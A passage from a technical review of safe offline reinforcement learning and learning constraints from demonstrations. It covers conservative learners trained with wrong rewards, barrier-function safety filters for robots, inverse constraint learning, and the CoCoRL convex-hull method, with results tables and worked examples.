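Conservative Q-Learning almost always failed with wrong rewards on walker2d, except on the expert recordings, but this may be due to a change in the data rather than the rewards. With the mediocre recordings, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues had also deleted the steps in which the robot fell, because an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling. When they deleted the same steps but kept the true reward, Conservative Q-Learning scored 2.1, while ATAC scored 86.4. They suggest that the missing end signals made training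 unstable.

Deleting the falls from the data gave the agents information about safety that the wrong rewards did not. The tuning also relied on the true reward, because for every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and reward and kept the one that scored best on the real task. A designer who did not know the true reward could not have done this.

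The arm tasks have a different length bias. Failed attempts stop after 500 steps, while successful ones count as lasting for ever because Li and colleagues added a marker to the end of each. Without the marker, all the recordings would have had the same length. ATAC inserted a peg in 82 per cent of trials with the true reward and in 83 to 92 per cent with wrong rewards, compared with 58 per cent for plain copying. On the drawer-opening task, copying succeeded in 88 per cent of trials, while ATAC succeeded in 72 per cent with the true reward and 35 per cent with zero rewards.

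### Deleting the costly steps

The theorem suggests that removing the unsafe steps from the data before training is a simple way to make an agent safe. If the remaining data covers only safe situations, and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently conservative learner will very probably stay within them too.

Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated point robot or car presses buttons, drives in circles, reaches goals or pushes objects. The datasets record a cost whenever the robot does something unsafe. The researchers deleted every step with a cost above zero and then trained ATAC and PSPI as usual with the true reward. They counted an agent as safe if its normalised cost was at most 1.

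ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 datasets and PSPI on six. The best specialised algorithm for each dataset, which learned from all the data and knew the cost limit, was safe on seven. But in the circle tasks, costs stayed far above the limit:

| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier circle | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| Point robot, harder circle | 4.45 | 2.84 | 1.05 |
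| Car, easier circle | 5.51 | 5.92 | 1.73 |
| Car, harder circle | 5.96 | 5.99 | 2.53 |

ATAC and PSPI also far exceeded the limit when the point robot had to reach goals at the harder level, with costs of 2.30 and 2.55. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from the circle datasets, since other algorithms struggle with them too. The 0.69 shows that at least one algorithm can learn it. The high costs may also arise because deleting the costly steps removes the evidence of which steps are costly. A neural network that has seen the robot approach a boundary, but never cross it, may value the crossing much like the steps before it.

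### What the cost function forbids and permits

Both kinds of error arise because c depends on whether an action is in the data, not on whether it does harm. Every action outside the support has a cost of 1, so the learner wrongly forbids any that are safe, such as putting on oven gloves if nothing in the kitchen recordings was hot. Actions inside the support have a cost of 0, even if they are harmful. If somebody in the recordings once reached across a lit burner without getting burned, the learner wrongly permits doing it again.

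Adding recordings can only enlarge the support, so it can reduce the number of wrongly forbidden actions but never the number of wrongly permitted ones. Suppose the robot with 700 safe and 300 unsafe actions has recordings of 200 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones. Restricting it to recorded actions wrongly forbids 500 actions and wrongly permits 5. If more recordings add 100 safe actions and 3 unsafe ones, the restriction wrongly forbids 400 and wrongly permits 8.

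A correct reward can still steer the agent away from harmful actions in the data if the data also includes safer actions that earn more reward. But no reward in the dataset can make an unrecorded action available, because every reward label belongs to a recorded step.

The theorem treats an action that people took once the same as one they took a thousand times, but working algorithms usually don't. PEVI subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the estimated value of an action recorded n times, so the penalty for a single recording is ten times that for a hundred. This gives some protection against a rare recorded mistake, but also discourages sensible actions that are rare.

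### When the data leans the right way

Staying within the data produces good behaviour only if the data favours it, a condition Li and colleagues call positive data bias. They consider every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for some wrong reward, and measure how far each falls short of the best policy under the true reward. If the largest shortfall is about ε, the data is 1/ε-positively biased, so the bias is stronger when this shortfall is smaller and infinite when it is zero.

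Data from an optimal policy has infinite positive bias for any wrong reward, because an agent can stay within the data only by following that policy. Length bias is another source of positive bias, and it can work even when the recorded behaviour is quite poor, as in the lava grid, where four-fifths of the episodes fail.

To estimate the bias, Li and colleagues train an algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards and take the worst result, J_worst. With J* as the best achievable result, the estimate is

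J* / (J* − J_worst)

If 100 is the best score, the mediocre hopper recordings give 100/8.5, or about 12, and the mixed HalfCheetah recordings give 100/59, or about 1.7. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a check on benchmark results, because an algorithm may score well without learning much from the reward.

Li and colleagues also warn that data can be biased against what its user wants, for example by race or gender, and that even the right reward would not then produce the right behaviour. Suppose a bank's records contain no approved loans for people from one district. Approving such a loan is outside the data's support, so the learner will refuse them all, whatever reward the bank assigns to repaid loans. They note that relabelling the rewards does not easily correct this kind of bias, so people have to address it when they collect the data.

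### A filter for robots

The same principle can restrict an existing controller. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that checks each action a robot's controller proposes. If the action would lead away from the situations in a set of safe demonstrations, the filter replaces it with the closest action that would not.

The filter is based on a control barrier function, a tool from control theory. This function, B, is zero or positive in safe situations and negative in all others. At each moment the filter chooses the action u that solves

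minimise |u − u_ref|² subject to dB/dt ≥ −kB

where u_ref is the action the controller proposed and k is a positive constant. If k is 0.5 per second and B is 2, then B may fall by at most 1 per second. At B = 0 it may not fall at all, so the robot stays on the safe side of the boundary.

Engineers usually need a model of the robot and a definition of safety to construct B. Castañeda and colleagues learn B from only camera images and safe demonstrations. They first train one network to predict which actions the demonstrator would take and another to predict the results of actions. They then draw random actions in each recorded situation. If the first network gives an action a probability density below a threshold, they use the second to simulate the action for one step and label the resulting situation unsafe. They then train B to be positive in recorded situations, negative in those labelled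 unsafe, and consistent with the inequality for recorded actions.

"Unsafe" here means only that the demonstrator would have been unlikely to go there, so a harmless detour can get the same label as a collision. The method relies entirely on the demonstrator's judgement of what is safe. It also offers no guarantee, because training enforces the conditions on B only at a finite number of points.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations. In one, a robot heads straight for its goal in a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car drives straight ahead in a corridor with four right-angled turns. They compared the barrier with two other filters. A density filter permits an action only if the demonstrator was likely enough to take it, and an ensemble filter permits an action only if several models agree on its result. They varied the thresholds of these two filters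 but reported only one setting for the barrier.

| Filter | Room: time in collision | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Density, loose | 35.6% | 86 | 21.9% | 714 |
| Density, medium | 13.9% | 146 | 14.4% | 727 |
| Density, strict | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble, three thresholds | 42.9–43.9% | 53–150 | 78.6–81.5% | 29–209 |

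Time in collision includes time outside the room, and intervention is the sum of the squared changes to the controller's actions. A stricter density filter reduced collisions but intervened more. The barrier did better on both measures than every density filter except the loosest, which intervened slightly less in the room but left the robot in collision more than a third of the time. One likely reason is that the barrier filters actions by where they lead, while the density filter does so only by whether the demonstrator would have taken them. The intervention figures include both necessary and needless corrections, so they do not show how many safe actions the barrier wrongly forbade.

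### Adding recordings of failure

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) reports much worse results from a later test of the same kind of barrier, on a robot that moves around a circular obstacle. When the robot used a controller trained to copy the recordings, adding the barrier reduced collisions from 22 to 3 per cent of runs, but the robot reached its goal in only 10 per cent of runs, down from 96 per cent. With a simple hand-designed controller, the barrier led to a collision in every run.

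Tabbara and Sibai think the recordings were too close together. Situations that the method generated and labelled unsafe overlapped with recorded safe ones, so the training labels contradicted each other. They also found the method sensitive to its density threshold, and a different threshold might have helped.

Their own version learns from recordings labelled safe or unsafe, and adds a penalty modelled on Conservative Q-Learning. The penalty lowers B in the situations that random actions would lead to but, unlike the one in Conservative Q-Learning, does not raise B in recorded situations. In the obstacle task, this filter prevented every collision and kept success above 90 per cent with each controller. A barrier trained on the same labels without the penalty did equally well, so the improvement in that task came from the examples of failure. The penalty did make a difference when the robot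 worked from images. With the copying controller, it raised success from 68 to 86 per cent and cut collisions from 6 per cent to none.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also guards against both known failures and unfamiliar situations. Its filter, UNISafe, treats a situation as a failure if it resembles a recorded failure or if an ensemble of models gives predictions that differ too much about how the robot would get there. UNISafe uses held-out recordings to set the limit on this difference, so that it rarely counts familiar behaviour as unfamiliar.

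In one simulation, a car had to stay between two boundaries, and the data contained only safe driving. Because Seo and colleagues knew which situations were really safe, they could measure both errors directly:

| Limit on disagreement | Safe situations wrongly forbidden | Unsafe situations wrongly permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter by 0.3 | 15% | 4% |
| As set from the recordings | 7% | 5% |
| Looser by 0.3 | 2% | 57% |

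Loosening the limit permitted 5 percentage points more of the safe situations, but also 52 points more of the unsafe ones. Tightening it by the same amount forbade 8 points more of the safe situations and only 1 point more of the unsafe ones.

In a harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
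|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter trained only on successes prevented about a third of the failures. UNISafe prevented half but left more attempts unfinished. It also overrode the controller in 38 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for the filter trained on successes.

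Other successors change how the filter learns its boundary. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a barrier from recorded steps and keeps actions outside the data from influencing its training targets, whereas Castañeda and colleagues deliberately simulated such actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives an example of a wrongly forbidden action: an earlier type of filter prevented a robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also stopped it from lifting the bag at all. That filter's value estimates came from data gathered by a cautious safety policy and were poor for the actions an ordinary controller takes. The new filter has a smoother measure of safety and guides the robot to a safe grasp, after which the robot completes the lift.

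*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) trains an agent on its own attempts as well as on fixed recordings, in mazes whose walls move during training. The agent's barrier rejected unsafe moves even where the expert's recorded paths ran through what was now an obstacle, and there were no collisions in a new arrangement of obstacles. Some of the information about danger therefore came from trials that an offline learner could not make.

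Filters can also cause the problem they are meant to prevent. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a correction may move a robot into a position its demonstrations never included, where its policy is unreliable. It proposes collecting more varied demonstrations in advance. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, variety gave agents with wrong rewards more ways to behave badly while staying within the data. A policy that only imitates has no reward to mislead it, but it may still copy any unsafe behaviour in the extra demonstrations.

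## Constraints inferred from what an expert did not do

A conservative offline learner avoids an action just because the data does not contain it. Inverse constraint learning also factors in what the expert could have gained by taking it. If a cook carries plates one at a time, although carrying a stack of six would clear the table much sooner, carrying six is probably unsafe. If the same cook never juggles the plates, that is only weak evidence that juggling is dangerous, because it would not have cleared the table faster.

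*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a rule for judging every action the expert didn't take in every situation. If the action would have earned more than the expert's, it must break the constraint. Otherwise it gets no penalty, since the expert's behaviour makes sense without one. The rule gives the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations, so it can wrongly permit harmful actions. For example, throwing a plate on the floor doesn't help make toast, so recordings of toast-making give no reason to forbid it. An agent that pursues only reward has no motive to throw the plate while making toast, but it would have one in a task where rough handling saves time.

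### A game between two players

Kim and colleagues set the problem up as a game. A policy player looks for the most rewarding behaviour that satisfies the current constraint. A constraint player looks for the constraint that most penalises this behaviour relative to the expert's. The designer supplies the reward, recordings of the expert and a family of candidate constraints that must include the true one. Writing π_E for the expert's policy, the aim is to

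maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every candidate c

The limit is whatever cost the expert incurs, so the learner has to be as safe as the expert, which may not be perfectly safe. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Start with any candidate constraint c.
2. Train a policy to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost under c no higher than the expert's. The training subtracts λc from the reward at each step, and raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit.
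3. Choose the new c that gives the policies trained so far the highest average cost relative to the expert, less a term that keeps c from changing abruptly.
4. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates such rounds with an agent crossing a grid. With no constraint, the agent heads straight for the goal. The expert took a different route, so the first constraint forbids part of the direct path. The agent then finds the next-best path, and the constraint grows again. The process ends when the agent follows the expert's route.

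Kim and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a constraint whose best policy π satisfies

J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) and J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) ≤ ε̄T

where c\* is the true constraint and T is the number of steps in a run. The constraint player's average regret, ε̄, is how far its choices fell short, per step, of the best single choice in hindsight. It shrinks as the rounds continue. If ε̄ is 0.001 and a run lasts 1,000 steps, the policy's true cost is at most 1 above the expert's.

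The reward guarantee holds because the expert's policy always meets the limit in step 2, so the best policy within that limit gets at least as much reward as the expert's. The safety guarantee holds because c\* is one of the candidates. If the trained policies kept violating c\* more than the expert did, the constraint player would have done better to choose c\*, and its regret would be large. Neither argument requires the learned constraint to equal c\*, only that it rule out the unsafe behaviour that would increase reward in this task.

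Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which earns reward for moving forward. One expert kept below a speed limit and another stayed on one side of a slanted line. The candidate constraints were linear functions of speed or position, and each expert supplied 20 recordings. After ten rounds, the learned position limit matched the true one to three decimal places and the speed limit was off by 0.006. Both policies earned more than their experts. The position-limited policy had a lower cost than its expert, while the speed-limited policy had a cost about 22 higher. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, the method no longer found the exact limits, but the policies still earned more than the experts and were just as safe.

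### The robot that only made toast

With a more flexible family of constraints, one task is usually not enough to identify the constraint. Designers often reward a policy for keeping some randomness in its choices, which helps it explore. Such a policy has some chance of visiting every state it can reach, while the expert goes only where the task requires. The constraint player gains by forbidding any state that the learner visits more often than the expert, so it forbids every state the expert never visited. Kim and colleagues say this bans "*all untaken* rather than just *unsafe* behavior".

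Suppose a kitchen robot has only recordings of someone making toast. The learner averages 0.4 steps per run filling the kettle and 0.4 steps dropping plates, while the expert does neither. The constraint player gains equally from forbidding each, so it forbids both, and the robot cannot make tea when someone later asks. The table shows what changes when recordings of tea-making are added, with steps summed across the tasks.

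| Recordings | Behaviour | Learner's steps | Expert's steps | Gain from forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | Filling the kettle | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Toast | Dropping plates | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Toast and tea | Filling the kettle | 5.4 | 6 | −0.6 |
| Toast and tea | Dropping plates | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share one constraint. Forbidding the kettle now lowers the constraint player's overall score, while forbidding dropped plates raises it more than before. In every round, their multi-task algorithm trains a separate policy for each task, then chooses one constraint for all of them, discarding any candidate that the expert breaks in any task. But if none of the tasks involves opening a window, the robot may still wrongly treat that as forbidden.

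The excessive strictness comes from comparing a learner that explores widely with an expert that doesn't. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that one task would be enough if the expert also had some probability of visiting every state from which it could stay safe. They note that this is hard to guarantee in practice, and that several tasks cover the states more thoroughly.

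Another response keeps the single task but softens the penalty. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, warn that judging whole runs can make an agent too cautious, because one unfamiliar step may lead to the entire run being judged unsafe. Judging whole runs can also make the agent reckless if a high reward outweighs doubts about safety. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges each step separately. It discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in the nearest demonstrated state, and rewards it for returning to familiar states. The agent has to learn this by trying actions in the environment.

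### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues tested the multi-task method in a maze where the ant could walk through walls at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal and two starting points. A neural network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A network trained on all ten approximately recovered the real walls, and its policies matched the experts' reward and cost after one round.

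Training ten separate networks and combining them afterwards did not work, whether the researchers averaged their outputs or took the highest. This is probably because the other nine networks learn to forbid a corridor that was used in only one task, and neither method removes the ban. The joint network's training data include the one expert who used the corridor, so it can learn that the corridor is allowed.

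### Four hundred experts

Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which demonstrations identify the true constraint. They describe a policy by how often, on average, it uses each state-action pair. In a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, that description is a list of 400 numbers, and the constraint is a list of 400 unknown costs. Two experts who both reach the cost limit have the same expected cost, which gives one equation in the unknown costs.

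For example, suppose one worker grips plates hard four times and softly twice in each run, while another grips them hard three times and softly four times. Both reach the limit on wear, and waiting causes none. If h and s are the wear from a hard and a soft grip, then 4h + 2s = 3h + 4s, so a hard grip causes twice as much wear as a soft one.

Comparing 400 experts gives 399 independent equations, enough to determine all 400 costs up to a common scale. The condition therefore requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Every expert must be optimal, no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others', and each must have a task in which breaking the constraint would increase its reward. An expert who would gain no reward by breaking the constraint may stay below the limit, and then contributes no equation.

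This condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because it assumes that the cost of one pair can't be inferred from the cost of any other. A linear limit has only a few unknowns, so recordings of the ant doing one task were enough. In the maze, which the planner also divided into a 10-by-10 grid, ten tasks recovered most of the structure.

Kim and colleagues argue that identification is usually too ambitious a goal anyway, since a robot needs the right constraint only where its tasks might take it. If tasks arrive at random from a fixed distribution, it is enough to see a sample of them. The number required grows with

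log(N/δ) · T²/ε²

where N is the number of candidate constraints, δ is the accepted chance of failure and ε is the accepted error. At 95 per cent confidence, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the number of tasks by only about 70 per cent, while halving the error quadruples it. The learned policies are then nearly as safe and as well rewarded as the experts, but only on average over tasks. A robot could do well at a thousand ordinary tasks and still behave dangerously in a rare one.

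### Marking cells as safe or unsafe

Earlier work tried to recover the constraint itself. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) divides the space into cells and labels each one safe or unsafe. All cells on a demonstrated path are safe. If the demonstrator took the safe path that scores best on the task's objective, then any path to the same goal that scores better must contain at least one unsafe cell. The method samples many such paths, and a solver looks for labels that satisfy all these conditions.

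People seldom find the path that exactly minimises the objective, so the method can allow for some error. In a driving test with human demonstrators, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe if its objective value was less than 90 per cent of the recorded path's. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the assumed probability that the path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0.

In one example, a five-by-five grid contains a U-shaped unsafe region, and the demonstrator takes the shortest safe path. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets.

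| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also fit the cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which gives the 2⁸ = 256 sets in the middle column. The more efficient paths show that six of the eight are unsafe and that at least one of the other two, A and B, is unsafe. They don't show which, because no task in this grid has a more efficient path that goes through only one of the two.

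Suppose A and B are both unsafe. The learner could still conclude that only A is unsafe, that only B is, or that both are. These answers fit the data equally well, because each explains why the experts avoided the shorter paths, and they differ only about places no expert went. If the learner settles on only A, it wrongly permits B, and the robot will go to B if it later has to fetch a cup from there. More demonstrations of shortest paths could not have prevented this. Concluding that both are unsafe would be safer, but if only one really were, the learner would wrongly forbid the other.

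The cautious version of the method counts a cell as proven unsafe only if every remaining answer includes it, so it proves nothing about A or B. Chou and colleagues also show that this version cannot prove cells unsafe if they lie deeper inside an unsafe region than the robot can move in one step. A path to those cells has to cross other unsafe cells first, and any of those could explain why the expert avoided the path.

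### What a known shape adds

The grid method can prove a cell safe only if a demonstration visits it. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a shape whose dimensions are unknown. If the safe tilts of a cup form a single range, and the demonstrations include tilts of 5 and 20 degrees, every tilt in between is also safe.

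To classify any other point, the solver assumes that it is unsafe and looks for a shape that fits the data. If no shape fits, the point must be safe. The solver also tries assuming that the point is safe, and if no shape fits then, the point must be unsafe. If shapes fit under both assumptions, the answer is "unsure". With seven demonstrations, the method recovered limits on the position and orientation of a robot arm's gripper almost exactly. These limits form a box in six dimensions, where a grid with ten cells along each side would have a million cells. Two demonstrations were enough to recover a drone's limits on rotation speed. However, the researchers had chosen demonstrations that were informative about the constraint.

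The proofs depend on the assumed shape. A U-shaped obstacle needs three boxes, and with only two, the method wrongly forbade some of the safe space around the obstacle. Allowing more boxes than necessary keeps the proofs valid but can leave more points that can't be proved either safe or unsafe.

Kim and colleagues' method also benefits from a restricted family of candidates, but it finds higher-reward alternatives by training policies, because sampling whole paths is impractical when a run lasts a thousand steps. They compared it with an adaptation of Chou and colleagues' 2018 method that explored with a trained policy. On the ant's position limit, the adaptation's cost was 1,958 above the expert's, while the cost of Kim and colleagues' method was 134 below it. The adaptation estimated the constraint only once and replaced the original sampling and solver, so this was not a direct test of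 the 2018 method.

More recent work combines the two approaches. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains a model of the robot's movements on safe demonstrations alone. When the form of the constraint is known, the method solves directly for the unknown number in it. In two tasks, the true rule was that the robot must not go back past −3 on a line. From one recording of each task, the method put the limit at −2.98 in the first and −2.05 in the second, where it wrongly forbade a strip nearly one unit wide. ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from possibly unsafe recordings as well as safe ones, put the limits at −1.23 and −3.99. It wrongly forbade a strip 1.77 units wide in the first task and wrongly permitted a strip 0.99 units wide in the second.

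When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues make small random changes to the expert's actions and simulate the results. If a changed sequence would have received a higher reward than the expert's, they train the constraint to classify it as unsafe. They prove that such a sequence must break the constraint if the expert was optimal and the predictions are exact. In four mazes, the overlap between learned and true unsafe areas averaged 0.71 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, the method had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE, but a lower reward on three of them. It learned without recordings of unsafe behaviour, but the accuracy of its labels depends on how well it predicts the results of movements nobody demonstrated.

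### Constraints that fit only one robot or one reward

Even a constraint learned correctly from one robot may not suit another. Qadri and colleagues show that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable for that robot, which can be a larger set than the failures themselves. A car that is speeding towards a tree and can no longer stop has not crashed yet, but a safe driver never gets into that position. A learner that sees only safe demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish the tree from the area just in front of it.

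The size of this area depends on how well the vehicle can brake and turn. Qadri and colleagues applied Kim and colleagues' method to two simulated cars, one much more agile than the other, with about 200 demonstrations each. The less agile car produced a larger forbidden area. If that constraint were used for the agile car, it would wrongly forbid places where the car could still turn away. Both learned constraints also contained errors where the demonstrations were sparse. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from several kinds of vehicle and forbidding only what all the resulting constraints forbid.

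The larger set is useful for a safety filter on the same robot, because the filter has to act before failure becomes inevitable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' method to train such a filter.

Most of these methods also assume the designer knows what the expert was trying to achieve. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same behaviour, so researchers usually fix the reward to make the constraint easier to determine. If a cook avoids the blender because it is noisy, but the robot's reward counts only speed, the robot will infer that the blender is unsafe. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate such individual preferences from the constraints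 all the experts share. A designer can also do without the reward by limiting the robot to mixtures of demonstrated policies.

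## Driving policies limited to mixtures of demonstrated ones

CoCoRL is an algorithm that learns limits on behaviour from safe demonstrations without knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, with driving as their main example. Recorded drivers have different destinations and preferred speeds, and nobody has written their aims down, but they share some limits, such as those on crashing and tailgating. Most methods of inverse constraint learning would need to know each driver's reward. CoCoRL instead permits only policies whose average behaviour matches some mixture of the demonstrated policies.

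### Why mixtures are safe

The designer first lists some features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe each step. One feature might be 1 when the car is above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. A policy's feature expectations are the expected totals of these numbers over a run:

f(π) = E[Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)]

If we ignore the discount γ, a driver's feature expectations might be 0.2 minutes of speeding and 0.6 minutes of tailgating per trip. Each policy corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per feature.

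CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features. A policy's expected cost is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals f(π), so J(π, c) = φ · f(π), where φ is the list of weights for cost c. The policy is safe if each expected cost is at most that cost's limit δ. The learner is given neither the weights nor the limits.

Now take two safe policies, π₁ and π₂, and choose between them before each trip by tossing a weighted coin that picks π₁ with probability λ. The mixture's totals are a weighted average of the two policies' totals, and so is its cost:

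J(mixture, c) = λ · J(π₁, c) + (1 − λ) · J(π₂, c) ≤ λδ + (1 − λ)δ = δ

The mixture is therefore safe too. The argument works for any number of policies and for every limit at once.

The points that such mixtures can reach form the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two features, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins at the demonstrated points. CoCoRL permits any policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull, even if the policy is not a mixture of demonstrated ones. Each flat side of the hull corresponds to a linear inequality, which sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of the feature expectations. These limits define a constrained decision process that a standard algorithm can solve for any new reward.

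### An example with two features

Let x be the average minutes of speeding per trip and y the average minutes of tailgating. The true limit, unknown to the learner, is x + y ≤ 1. Three safe drivers have totals of (0.2, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2). Their hull is a triangle, which gives three inferred limits:

x ≥ 0.2, y ≥ 0.2 and x + y ≤ 0.8

A policy at (0.45, 0.45) is safe, because its total is 0.9, but the learner wrongly forbids it. The learner also forbids (0.1, 0.1), although that policy speeds and tailgates less than any of the drivers. It has no information that speeding is bad, so it infers a minimum amount of speeding as well as a maximum. If every combination of non-negative totals is possible, the triangle covers only 16 per cent of the safe combinations.

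A fourth driver at (0.5, 0.5) raises this to 24 per cent. The learner now permits (0.45, 0.45), a mixture of one part (0.2, 0.2) to five parts (0.5, 0.5).

If the fourth driver is instead unsafe, at (0.9, 0.3), the learner wrongly permits (0.825, 0.275), a mixture of three parts (0.9, 0.3) to one part (0.6, 0.2). Its total is 1.1, which exceeds the limit.

| Demonstrations | (0.45, 0.45), safe | (0.825, 0.275), unsafe | Highest permitted x + y |
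|---|---|---|---|
| The three safe drivers | Forbidden | Forbidden | 0.8 |
| With (0.5, 0.5) added | Permitted | Forbidden | 1.0 |
| With (0.9, 0.3) added | Permitted | Permitted | 1.2 |

The unsafe driver also makes the learner permit (0.45, 0.45). A designer who checked only whether the learner forbade fewer safe behaviours would see an improvement in both cases.

### No larger set is certain to be safe

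Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set that anyone can certify as safe from the same demonstrations without further assumptions. In a second world where the limit is x + y ≤ 0.8, the three drivers would still be safe, and if they had no preference between routes or speeds, their behaviour would be as good for them as any other. The recordings from the two worlds would be identical, but (0.45, 0.45) is safe in the first and unsafe in the second. The general proof takes the sides of the hull as the true limits, which makes every policy outside the hull unsafe without changing the demonstrations. In the terms of Ben-David and colleagues, the hull is the closure, the set of policies that every candidate rule permits.

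With stronger assumptions, we can also infer from the data that some policies are unsafe. Suppose that each driver had the best safe policy for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and that no driver was indifferent between all the demonstrated policies. The driver at (0.2, 0.6) must then have gained by moving away from the other two drivers' points. Moving further the same way, to (0.1, 0.8), would have gained more, so that policy must be unsafe. Inverse constraint learning uses similar reasoning but assumes a known reward. In the example the conclusion is wrong, because (0.1, 0.8) has a total of only 0.9 and is safe. The drivers there kept well within the limit, so their policies were not optimal as assumed. Even under these assumptions, it would remain uncertain whether (0.45, 0.45) is safe.

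### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee requires every demonstration to be safe, which is doubtful for human drivers. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) notes that road accidents kill more than 1.19 million people a year, mostly through human error, so copying human driving is not always desirable. Lindner and colleagues used synthetic demonstrations that an optimiser produced under the true limits, so their experiments did not test the assumption that demonstrations are safe.

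The harm from an unsafe demonstration is limited, because a mixture's cost is an average of the demonstrators' costs and cannot exceed the highest of them. However, the learner looks for the mixture with the highest reward, and breaking limits often increases reward. If one driver in 200 speeds, a system that copies drivers at random will speed on one trip in 200, but CoCoRL with a reward for saving time could adopt that driver's policy on every trip.

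The costs must also be weighted sums of the listed features. If the list omits the distance to cyclists, a policy can stay in the hull while passing them far too closely. The relevant feature may be hard to find in recordings. According to *RedLight-VLA* (2026), a driver's recorded path does not explicitly show which traffic light or stop line determined the correct action, and events governed by such traffic rules are rare in driving logs.

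A cost may also depend on a combination of features. Suppose that speeding and tailgating are dangerous only together. One driver speeds for 0.4 minutes per trip on empty roads, and another tailgates for 0.4 minutes per trip in slow traffic. An equal mixture of the two averages 0.2 minutes of each per trip and is safe, because neither driver does both at once. But a policy that speeds while tailgating for 0.2 minutes per trip has the same averages, so the learner wrongly permits it. Adding "speeding while tailgating" as a third feature would fix this.

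The limits apply to expected totals, not to single runs. Liu and colleagues call such limits soft, because some runs may exceed the ceiling if others stay far enough below it. If every demonstrated trip includes 0.2 minutes of speeding, the learner also permits a policy that speeds for a full minute on one trip in five. This is a mistake if the real rule is that no trip may include more than half a minute. The problem doesn't arise for anything that no demonstrator ever does. If all the demonstrators have an expected total of zero collisions, so does every policy in the hull, and because a run can't have fewer than zero collisions, none of these policies ever collides.

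The learner has to estimate each demonstrator's totals from a limited number of trips, so a policy in the estimated hull may exceed a limit slightly. Halving this error takes about four times as many trips from each demonstrator. Lindner and colleagues also describe a stricter version that permits only policies that lie in every hull consistent with the uncertainty in the estimates. With few trips per demonstrator, there may be no such policies, and the learner then forbids everything.

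### The price of wrongly forbidden behaviour

Policy regret measures how much reward the learner loses by staying in the hull:

regret = (best reward of any safe policy) − (best reward of any policy in the hull)

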